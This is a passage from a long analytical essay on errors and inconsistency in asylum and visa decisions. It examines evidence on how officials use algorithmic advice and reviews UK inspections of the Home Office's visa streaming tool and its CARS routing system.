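These are the most extreme pairs, so their differences partly reflect luck. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) notes that the Miami range covers 23 judges with at least 50 Colombian cases each. If all 23 had applied the same standard, chance would typically have spread their grant rates over a little less than 30 percentage points. But the actual spread was 83 points, and still 71 without the highest and lowest judges.

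Disagreement on this scale sets a minimum error rate, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. Suppose every case has one right answer. When two judges would decide the same case differently, one of them must be wrong. Judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% on the same mix of cases would disagree about at least 83% of them, so their error rates must add up to at least 83%. On average, the two judges get at least four cases in ten wrong. Similar grant rates would not show that judges make few errors, because two judges who each grant half their cases could be granting different halves.

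Cases are not always assigned to judges at random. TRAC, an American research group that publishes judges' asylum records, warns that some judges have specialised dockets or hearing locations, which changes the cases they see. Statistical models can allow for some of these differences. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* describes one by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, covering 2007 to 2014. The office estimated how much a representative applicant's chance of asylum would vary between judges with the same recorded characteristics. The 95% range was 47 percentage points wide for people who applied on their own initiative and 57 points wide for those who sought asylum as a defence against removal.

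Individual officials are also inconsistent from one case to the next. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether asylum judges were less likely to grant a case if they had granted the one before. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of identical outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely next time, as when someone expects tails after three heads. Judges took cases in order of arrival, and the researchers controlled for recent grant rates in the rest of the court, so a judge's previous decision should not have predicted the next one.

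It did predict something. Among judges without a strong leaning either way, the chance of a grant fell by about 1 percentage point after one grant, the ABA Journal reported. It was 5.5 points lower after two grants than after two denials. If a is the overall grant rate and β is the fall in the chance of a grant after a previous grant, the share of decisions that the effect reverses is:

2 × β × a × (1 − a)

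A judge who grants half of all cases and has a β of 1 point would therefore reverse 0.5% of decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that the effect reverses up to 2% of asylum decisions. In the later version of the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) add that they cannot completely rule out another explanation, that a strong case makes the next one look weaker. Under either explanation, the order of the cases affects the outcome, though far less than the choice of judge does.

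It is uncertain how much of this applies to visas. Asylum cases often depend on whether the official believes a story that is hard to check, while many visitor applications are easy to decide, so visa officers probably disagree less often overall. The order effect could be a greater concern for them. Chen and colleagues found it stronger when consecutive cases were similar and close together in time, and a visa officer may decide dozens of family-visit applications in one day.

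### Differences between consulates

Comparable studies of consular officers are hard to find, and US practice helps explain why. US courts rarely review visa refusals (Stuebner 2024, *Consular Nonreviewability After Department of State v. Muñoz*). According to the Cato Institute, the State Department's only refusal figures by country are for tourist and business visas. Country figures cannot show how much two officers at the same consulate disagree.

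Schengen countries, which share visa rules, refused 14.8% of applications worldwide in 2024, according to the European Commission (2025), which also publishes figures for each consulate. Refusal rates vary widely. Business Today (2026) reports that 15.8% of Indian applications in 2025 did not lead to a visa, compared with 46.1% of those made to Slovenia. Varma, in *Top 10 countries with the highest Schengen visa rejection rates*, found that several consulates in the United Arab Emirates turned away more than a third of local applicants.

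Slovenia's officers may be too strict, but its consulates may also receive weaker files, since applicants are not assigned to consulates at random. Suppose two consulates apply the same standard, refusing 5% of strong files and 60% of weak ones. If 90% of files are strong at the first and only half are strong at the second, the first refuses 10.5% of applicants and the second refuses 32.5%. A small consulate could receive many weak files if people who expect a refusal from a popular destination apply to a country they think is easier.

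Two consulates with equal refusal rates may still differ in accuracy. To test this, someone would have to send both consulates copies of the same files, or randomly assign applications to officers within one consulate and compare the results.

### Daily targets

British officers had daily targets for deciding applications. At Croydon the benchmark was 75 visit applications rated green, 35 rated amber or 25 rated red. In a seven-hour day, that allows five to six minutes for a green file and about 17 for a red one. Officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions each per day in late 2016, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes per decision. Senior managers replied that some decision-makers had been borrowed from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days.

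Pressure to work quickly most clearly harmed record-keeping. Croydon's officers had to photocopy documents themselves, and managers thought they often kept too few copies because the targets left no time for copying. In the earlier inspection, managers in Manila said that writing fuller notes on granted visas would take too long. Without those copies and notes, nobody can check whether speed also led to wrong decisions.

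The faster of the two offices had fewer disputed refusals. Istanbul's officers decided more visit applications per day than Croydon's in every month from June to October 2016. In the visit refusals sampled from January 2017, inspectors disputed 5 of 50 at Istanbul and 11 of 49 at Croydon. Croydon was badly short of managers, and those in post had little time to correct mistakes. One officer told the inspectors, "I've never had any feedback, so I assume that all my decisions are correct". Supervision may matter as much as the target.

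Bank lending provides better evidence that time and incentives affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which Indian loan officers reviewed real applications whose true quality the researchers knew. Among officers on flat pay who did not lean strongly towards approval or rejection, the order of the files reversed up to 9% of decisions. The effect was significantly smaller when pay depended more strongly on accuracy. It also weakened when officers spent longer on the application, whereas visa targets reward faster decisions.

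### What the refused would have done

An inspector can judge whether a refusal is supported by the file, but not whether the applicant would have gone home. In the invented caseload, officers refused 13,200 people, of whom 7,200, or 55%, would have complied with their visas. An inspector might still call only 7% of those refusals unreasonable, because the law allows an officer to refuse on reasonable doubt.

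A visitor's later conduct can be just as misleading about whether a grant was justified. When inspectors questioned a visa that Croydon had granted for a three-month visit, UKVI replied that the man had stayed only 30 days. The inspectors did not accept this as support for the decision because the officer had not shown why the man met the rules. A department needs to measure both the reasoning behind its decisions and their results.

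Governments are getting better at measuring results for people they admit. American consular staff use validation studies to see whether earlier visa holders with similar profiles "traveled well", in the words of Hopper, a former consular officer. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, produces statistics on overstayers and on people refused entry at the border, according to eu-LISA, the agency that publishes them. But neither the validation studies nor these statistics can show how people who were turned away would have behaved if they had been admitted.

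The nearest substitute is to follow people who were refused once and got a visa when they reapplied, like the woman in Nairobi. If nearly all of them went home on time, that would suggest that many first refusals were false. But few people reapply, and those who do are likely to have stronger cases or better papers, so their record would be weak evidence about everyone else whom officers refused.

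## Experiments on people deciding with algorithmic advice

Software can give an officer advice on a file, but the advice improves her decisions only if she follows it when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure how well people do this in experiments by choosing tasks with known answers and deliberately showing people wrong advice, neither of which a visa office can easily do.

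### People with AI against the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI's help. On average, people with the AI's help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone in each experiment, the people or the AI.

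The researchers expressed these gaps in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, people or AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the first figure means that the average person with AI beat about 74% of people working alone. The first comparison is the relevant one for a department that must have an officer decide every case, and the second for a department that could lawfully automate the decision.

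One experiment in the review used the same set-up for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better by copying all of them. When the task was to identify birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The participants must have had some sense of when to trust the AI, because copying its answers at random would have given them a score between 73% and 81%.

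Across the review, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. Visa officers may be better than the AI at checking an employer's letter, like the bird-watchers, and worse at forecasting who will overstay, like the hotel-review readers. The selective labels problem prevents anyone from scoring officers on those forecasts.

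The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, mostly in newer experiments. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 effects included a score for the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step.

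The update leaves out rule-based decision aids, so it is more relevant to a language model that summarises a file than to the simple rules most immigration departments run. It also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, as when Canada's software approves eligibility and an officer checks admissibility. But this finding comes from comparing separate experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to establish whether doing so helps.

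### The shortage of immigration experiments

Very few experiments concern immigration decisions. Nobody appears to have published one that randomly varies the advice visa officers see before they grant or refuse a visa. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) put language models in the immigration officer's role, but no people made decisions in the study, so it can't show how an officer would respond to a model's advice.

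Britain's Home Office has piloted AI tools that summarise asylum interviews and find country advice for caseworkers. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, the Home Office said the tools could save up to an hour per case. That figure doesn't show whether caseworkers noticed mistakes in the summaries. In its briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), the campaign group Open Rights Group complains that caseworkers do not have to check the tools' output against the original material. A caseworker who doesn't open the transcript can't tell if the summary left out a date.

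The nearest substitutes are experiments on people who apply eligibility rules or read applications for a living.

### Wrong suggestions to benefits caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people with benefits such as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules, such as whether a pensioner can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had chosen in advance which suggestions would be wrong. Between 53% and 100% of the suggestions were correct, depending on the group.

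Caseworkers alone answered 49% of the questions correctly. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised this by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 8. But on the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy from 38% with no suggestion to 20%, while a right one raised it to 73%.

A simple model fits these figures well. Suppose a caseworker copies the suggestion without thinking in a share d of cases, and otherwise answers as she would have done alone, with accuracy a. Her accuracy is then:

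with a right suggestion: d + (1 − d) × a

with a wrong suggestion: (1 − d) × a

The difference between the two is d, so here d is 73% − 20%, or 53%.

| Accuracy on the 35 questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 38% | 73% | 20% |
| Predicted if caseworkers copy 53% of suggestions | 38% | 71% | 18% |

On average, the caseworkers did about as well as people who copied half the suggestions and ignored the rest. They may not have worked this way, and some probably weighed every suggestion and were partly persuaded. But the result gives a rough estimate of the share of recommendations an officer copies, which determines how much her confirmation is worth. If she copied 53% of them, rather than the nine in ten assumed earlier, she would correct about 43% of the software's false refusals.

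Wrong suggestions were most harmful on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though that figure is imprecise because only four of the 35 questions were easy. They can do more harm there because caseworkers would get most easy questions right alone. If caseworkers alone get 80% right, a wrong suggestion that cuts this by two-thirds lowers accuracy by 53 points, while a right one can raise it by at most 20, so suggestions help only if more than 73% of them are right. Across all 35 questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18, so suggestions would help if just over a third were right. Software good enough to help with difficult visa files could therefore make decisions on simple ones worse.

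Caseworkers also ignored good advice. When every suggestion was right, they still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this rate did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality.

These caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims. They also had to answer without looking anything up, whereas a visa officer could check sources. More than a third failed a test of whether they were reading carefully. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers get distracted on the job too.

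### When advice agrees with a prejudice

People may follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence. This could have serious consequences for visas, since a risk rating may confirm what an officer already suspects about a nationality. The copying model leaves out this pattern because it is based on the assumption that people follow advice about everyone equally often.

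Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct discriminatory advice (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 people add up numbers and play a game in which players chose how much borrowed money to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between these people as job or loan applicants. Each professional saw 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well.

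A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the two groups with AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups followed the AI equally often.

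Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into a preference for men with the generic AI. Neither AI removed the preference for Germans.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. But calling this aversion understates the AI's influence, because a small effect on each choice was enough to reverse which gender the group favoured. Visa software could likewise change a nationality's refusal rate even if officers often overruled it.

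The pay scheme may have encouraged people to accept discrimination, because it rewarded good predictions rather than fairness. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An officer whose managers worry mainly about overstaying could face the same conflict.

Gaudeul and colleagues build on experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again the source made no significant difference. This selective adherence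 did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over discriminatory benefit checks in the Netherlands had made officials more careful.

A hiring experiment found a stronger effect. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

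Officials' overrides can reduce a disparity or widen it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of both. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation, and child-welfare staff using their own judgement reduced it to 9%. In Kentucky, judges replaced the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. To tell which effect its officers' overrides have, an immigration department would have to compare them by nationality and by whether they helped or harmed the applicant, not only count them.

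### Scores in front of experienced readers

The experiment closest to officers reading visa files took place in American college admissions. Lee and colleagues built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission about equally well. For each of 19,545 applicants, a selective university showed its admissions officers the score from one model, chosen at random. The two models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average. Because the choice of model was random, the researchers could measure how much an applicant gained when officers saw the higher score.

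Showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the score officers saw had little effect on their decisions. That may be a little too confident. The statistical uncertainty runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1, and since the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants when it showed the lower score, a rise of 1.1 points would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that officers simply copied the score, but not that it had a modest influence.

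Criminal courts provide similar evidence. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), researchers randomly varied whether a judge received a risk score before deciding what to do with an arrested person awaiting trial. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom it rated as risky. In Virginia felony sentencing, which Lee and colleagues also discuss, judges did give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores. But they were still lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time.

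The benefits caseworkers followed advice much more readily than the admissions officers, likely in part because they faced questions with a single right answer that they often didn't know. The admissions officers had a full application in front of them and years of practice at weighing one. If this explanation is right, a visa officer may pay little attention to a general risk score on a familiar kind of file, but rely heavily on a claim she can't quickly check, such as a summary of bank statements in a language she doesn't read.

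### Remedies for relying too much on advice

**Explanations.** In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, although designers often hope that explanations will help officers catch bad advice. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this too comes from comparing different experiments. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a researcher's article in The Parliament Magazine, reports a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice.

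The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see how much each characteristic, including gender, had added to an applicant's grade, yet the discriminatory grades still influenced them. An explanation can make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. Verbatim quotations from the rules or the applicant's documents are more promising, because an officer can check them against the source. Gosciak and colleagues recommended exploring such citations but had not yet established whether they make caseworkers more accurate.

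The Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination did not make professionals less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. A general warning may also make people distrust good suggestions as well as bad ones if they can't tell them apart.

Hiding a score from officers prevents them from deferring to it, and Canada already keeps its fraud tool's output from the officers who decide. The trial with the American judge in effect tested this remedy, since the judge saw no score in some cases, and hiding it made little difference. The benefits caseworkers scored 21 points higher with suggestions than without them, averaged over all the chatbots, so hiding the suggestions would have been a mistake. A visa department has a better case for hiding a forecast of overstaying, which officers can't verify, than for hiding a note that a bank statement is missing, which they can check in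 seconds.

**Asking for a judgement first.** An officer could record her own view before the software reveals its recommendation. The recommendation then can't influence how she reads the file, and the department learns how often it changes her mind. None of the individual trials described here compared this order with the usual one. Recording a view first may help less than it seems to, because an officer can still abandon a correct first answer. She also has to read the whole file, which takes much of the time the software was supposed to save. A department might therefore use this approach only for likely refusals, or for a random sample.

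Lower daily targets should help only if officers use the extra time to check the advice. The benefits caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so reading the suggestion probably replaced some of their own thinking. Extra time did help the Indian loan officers, but they had no algorithmic advice, and no trial described here changed the daily targets of officials who had it.

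A department can plant test files with deliberately wrong advice in an officer's queue and count how many of the errors she catches. Gosciak and colleagues did much the same in their experiment, so the method works as a measurement. Their design did not test whether it also keeps officers alert.

Testing one officer properly takes many planted files. If she accepts 18 of 20 wrong recommendations, her true acceptance rate could be from about 68% to 99%. Thirty officers with 20 files each would give an office-wide figure accurate to within 2 or 3 percentage points, or somewhat less accurate if officers differ a lot. The files also need answers that are certain, so a tester can plant a summary that misstates the shopkeeper's bank balance, but not a wrong forecast of whether the shopkeeper will go home, because nobody yet knows which forecast is wrong.

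### From a test session to a visa queue

People may work differently when they know they are in an experiment. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with eight adjudicators at Colorado's unemployment benefits agency. The adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers in 200 past cases, with a language model's help in some weeks but not others. Reviewers from the agency compared the drafts without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

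All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, and the reviewers did not clearly prefer the assisted drafts. The tool used a small model that the agency could run on its own secure system, so stronger models might do better. Two adjudicators whose unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues' improved markedly with the model, enough to close the gap. If that held for more people, this kind of help could reduce the differences between officials even where it does little for average performance.

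Reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI in the trial to the questions that the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. The trial may have attracted better adjudicators, freed them from the pressure of a backlog or made them more careful because they were being watched. People working without AI may therefore do much better in an experiment than in an office. If so, an experiment that finds no benefit from software could underestimate how much it would help a tired officer with a long queue.

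Other differences could increase over-reliance. Some caseworkers in Los Angeles saw as many as 21 wrong suggestions in 45 questions, but only 2% of applicants in the clear half of the invented visa caseload would breach their visas. At that rate, an officer who meets Croydon's old target of 75 green-rated applications a day would see one or two such people daily and would rarely learn which they were. From experience, she would have little reason to doubt the green rating. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often became slightly more likely to agree with it again, and a visa officer has years to form that habit. But the judges in Virginia used their scores less over time.

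Croydon's targets also gave officers about three times as long for a red file as for a green one. An officer with the extra time will probably find more reasons for doubt, even in an identical application. The higher refusal rate for red files would then make the rating look accurate. None of these experiments linked the advice to the time allowed, so they can't show how much of the gap between green and red refusal rates the extra time would explain.

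## Inspections of the United Kingdom's visa sorting tools

Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used software to rate visa applications green, amber or red before officers decided them. Officers had more time for red files than for green ones, so the rating and the extra time could each have affected refusals. The Home Office dropped this "streaming tool" during a court case and replaced it with one that sorts applications mainly by complexity. Both tools apply simple rules, so inspectors' findings about them are weak evidence of how a modern AI model would perform.

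### How the streaming tool worked

The streaming tool was a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions whose answers led to a rating. Bolt reports that it drew on data about known abuses, such as visitors breaking their visa conditions, and that staff updated it with intelligence and feedback from officers. Applications rated amber or red needed more scrutiny, which could include verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing the applicant's host in Britain.

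Officials defined a red application as one that seemed more likely to end in refusal because of the applicant's circumstances. Like Canada's learned rules, the rating therefore predicted refusals rather than breaches of visa conditions.

The rating also determined Croydon's daily targets, which were 75 green, 35 amber or 25 red files. Istanbul had a fourth rating, "super green", for files that needed little or no judgement. Staff below the usual officer grade could decide these, and the target was 100 a day, or about four minutes each.

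Small changes to the questions could affect many applications. Someone at Croydon once temporarily deleted a single question, and some applications that would normally have been green came out amber, so staff had to give them extra scrutiny.

### Refusals by colour

Bolt obtained Croydon's results for visit applications in January and February 2017. The numbers refused follow from his percentages.

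| Rating | Applications | Share refused | Number refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 494 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 693 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 3,301 |

Applications the tool rated red made up 27% of the total and 74% of the refusals. The tool may have been good at finding weak applications, but officers may also have refused some applications because of the red rating.

The copying model from the benefits experiment shows how far apart these explanations can be. Suppose officers follow the rating without thinking in a share d of cases, granting green applications and refusing red ones. In the remaining cases they judge the file on its merits, refusing a share g of green applications and r of red ones. Then:

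green refusals: (1 − d) × g = 3.64%

red refusals: d + (1 − d) × r = 51.41%

There are two equations and three unknowns, so many answers fit.

| Share of cases in which officers copy the rating | Green files refused on their merits | Red files refused on their merits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% | 51.4% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 35.2% |
| 48% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

In the last row, the rating is unrelated to the merits of a file, and copying produces the whole gap between green and red. The benefits caseworkers behaved as if they copied about 53% of suggestions, so a copying rate of 48% is not absurd. It is probably too high for Croydon, though, because some ratings reflected real evidence, such as earlier trips that ended on time. Officers also granted about 3,120 red applications in those two months, so they were not treating red as an instruction to refuse.

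Unlike with visitor applications, Croydon refused a smaller share of red settlement applications, from people who wanted to live in Britain, than of amber ones (about 28% against 37.5%). The daily target for settlement was 12 whatever the colour, so officers did not have extra time to find fault with red files. This is weak evidence that time explains part of the gap for visitors, because settlement has different requirements, such as a sponsor's income, and Bolt gives only percentages, which could come from as few as 18 red and 8 amber applications.

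The Home Office could have tested how far the colour ratings predicted refusals and how far they influenced them by hiding the colour from officers in a random sample of cases. Deleting the question also created an accidental experiment, because some applications were rated amber that would have been rated green a few days earlier. If officers refused these applications more often than similar ones before the deletion, the rating or the extra scrutiny must have been the reason. Bolt's report contains no such comparison.

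### Which decisions managers checked

Managers had to review decisions that went against the rating, such as granting a red application or refusing a green one, before the applicant received the result. They had to review decisions that agreed with the rating only if there was another reason, such as suspected deception. Croydon's officers went against the rating about 3,600 times in the two months. With five managers in post and 41 working days, that is roughly 18 reviews per manager per day.

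An officer therefore needed a busy manager's approval to grant a red application but could usually refuse one on her own. The rule provided a check on wrongful grants to red applicants and wrongful refusals of green ones, but not on wrongful refusals of red applicants or wrongful grants to green ones. Automation bias would produce the unchecked errors, so the reviews missed the cases in which the tool was most likely to have misled an officer.

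Random reviews could have filled the gap, but Croydon's managers said they had no time for them. Green grants would also have been hard to check later, because officers were told to keep no copies of the documents and to rely on their notes. In 13 of the 40 Croydon grants that inspectors sampled before their visit, those notes were standard text with little variation, including the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low." Managers told inspectors that the rating was only an indicator of risk, but they appeared to use it to justify decisions the inspectors disputed.

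### The legal challenge of 2020

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, challenged the tool in court in 2020. Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm* reports that the tool had become publicly known after a group of lawyers saw it on a visit to the visa centre in Sheffield. The Home Office admitted that it had a list of countries it considered riskier, but would not name them.

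JCWI and Foxglove argued that the tool discriminated by nationality, which counts as race under the Equality Act 2010. They also argued that its results were irrational because refusals counted as adverse events, which raised the risk rating of later applicants and created a feedback loop. Finally, they said the tool influenced decisions as well as sorting files, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) describes.

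Their case was weakest on whether the colour ratings influenced officers. They relied on the difference in success rates between red and green applications, which could have arisen without any influence. According to the blog, Foxglove also cited Bolt as saying that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool", but he had written only that it risked becoming one. The argument about feedback was stronger, because counting refusals as risk carries past unfairness into new ratings whether or not the colours sway officers.

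The Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them" and that it complied with the law. It also had a possible defence against claims of discrimination. The Equality Act lets a minister authorise officials to treat some nationalities differently, and an authorisation for extra scrutiny was in force at the time, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023).

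The Home Office withdrew the tool in early August 2020 as part of its response to the case, and no court ruled on the dispute. Neal, a later chief inspector, dates the suspension to 6 August, while a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024) gives 3 August. Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which supported the challenge, credits JCWI and Foxglove with influencing the decision. Senior officials told Neal's inspectors that the case had made them reconsider their approach, and that the drop in travel during the pandemic made it a good time to change systems.

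### Sorting by complexity instead

At first, staff sorted applications by hand using four tests:

- the applicant had travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the past five years;
- the trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income;
- the applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for the past two years;
- the stay would be shorter than a month.

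An application that met at least three of the tests was "non-complex" and went to a junior officer. All others were "complex" and went to an officer one grade higher. If the Nairobi shopkeeper's brother lived in Leeds, her three-week stay and two years in business would meet two of the tests. With an income of £6,000 a year, she could meet the cost test only by spending £600 or less, which might not cover her flight. The tests were easier to pass for people who had high incomes or had already travelled, though they did not mention nationality directly.

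Kapadia, a lawyer who reviewed the case five years later, writes that the Home Office had promised not to use nationality in the replacement. But in October 2021 it reintroduced a list of nationalities that could face stricter checks. The next month it moved much of the sorting into a Microsoft Access database and named the system the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS.

The Home Office's staff guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V)) (accessible)* (2023), describes a later version with three steps. CARS first compares the application with risk profiles and with a table of phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from earlier frauds. A match makes the application complex. If there is no match, CARS looks for a single strong sign in the applicant's favour or against them, such as a history of obeying the rules on past trips or a declared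 criminal record. If it finds none, it counts how many of nine weaker favourable attributes the applicant has. The applicant needs three, including at least one that officials can check against objective evidence or government records.

An application can therefore be classed as complex because it has too few favourable attributes, even if nothing in it is suspicious. It makes sense to give such an application to a more experienced officer, but having few favourable attributes is a poor reason to distrust the applicant.

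Junior officers may grant a visa but not refuse one, and must pass any application they have doubts about to a higher-grade officer. Approve-only automation divides the work in the same way, with software in place of the junior officer. This protects applicants from hasty refusals, but the daily targets gave junior officers a reason to grant visas too readily. They were supposed to decide 40 to 50 applications a day, and Neal found that the ones they passed to a higher-grade officer did not count towards the target.

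### Risk profiles based on nationality

A risk profile is a combination of attributes that the Home Office associates with abuse. One example in the guidance is first-time travellers of one nationality who work for a particular employer and have been sending forged bank statements. Neal's inspectors examined 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that were used to class applications as complex. None relied on nationality alone, although a separate rule classed applications from four nationalities as non-complex because officials considered those nationalities low-risk.

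A profile may single out a nationality only if that nationality is on a list authorised by a minister. Nationalities qualify because of how many of their citizens have claimed asylum in Britain, or because of refusals under rules on false information and deception. Past refusals can therefore still bring extra scrutiny to later applicants. This feedback loop is probably weaker than the one JCWI and Foxglove described, because a finding of deception usually needs firmer evidence than a doubt about whether someone will go home. But officials are also more likely to find forgeries among the people whose documents they check. In one week, Croydon identified 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for checks. The checks evidently caught fraud, but the count doesn't measure how much there was among people whose papers nobody checked.

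One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visit visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it by saying that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. With the costs and error rates used earlier, a 6% risk would justify an officer's attention but would be far too low to justify refusal. Those costs were for overstaying, though, and an asylum claim has different costs and may be well founded. The 6% also excludes applicants whom officers refused.

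The inspectors thought the profile was too broad and could not see how it would reduce the risk, since it did not require any particular check. The Home Office replied that sending these applications to a higher-grade officer was itself extra scrutiny. That may help if the officer examines the file more carefully, but if she only becomes more suspicious, she could refuse many people to stop a few, because 94% of visa holders who matched the profile had not claimed asylum.

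Another profile covered people born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres. CARS searched for place names, but the inspectors doubted that staff had entered every town or every English spelling of its name. Two neighbours with the same history could therefore get different treatment if they spelled their village's name differently.

The Home Office wrote an equality assessment for every profile, and the inspectors judged most of the ten they sampled to be very good. But five cited Wikipedia for statistics, and one cited an article about the wrong nationality. CARS treated one age group as non-complex worldwide under a rule missing from the published policy, while two risk profiles treated being in that age group as a sign of risk. Neal concluded that the Home Office was, on balance, meeting its equality duties but needed to review the profiles and assessments more reliably.

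### What 100 applications showed

Neal's inspectors sampled 100 visit applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022. CARS had routed 96 correctly. Another three started on the correct route, but staff should later have moved them to the complex group. One went to the non-complex group without meeting the criteria.

These results measure whether the system followed its own rules, not whether the applicants it classed as complex were harder to assess or more likely to break their visa conditions.

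Officers trusted the routing less than the 96% figure would suggest. Staff had to type some details into CARS by hand, including the applicant's income, sometimes after converting it into pounds. They had daily targets of 50 applications in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one said they were "just looking for trigger words". Officers reported that this work was causing a growing number of routing errors, and one had "no faith" in the results. A team leader in Liverpool had emailed staff to tell them to leave out income from investments or from friends and family, which could make many applicants look poorer than they were. Neal concluded that CARS was generally accurate given the information in it. However, an application could still go to the wrong officer if someone typed the wrong income.

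The inspectors also looked for signs that the routing had influenced decisions. They found none in 81 applications, but in the other 19 officers had written that they took the routing into account. Officers explained that this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it was needed to show that someone of the right grade had decided the case. These records are poor evidence either way, because the wording may have been standard and officers may not notice or write down that a label made them more suspicious.

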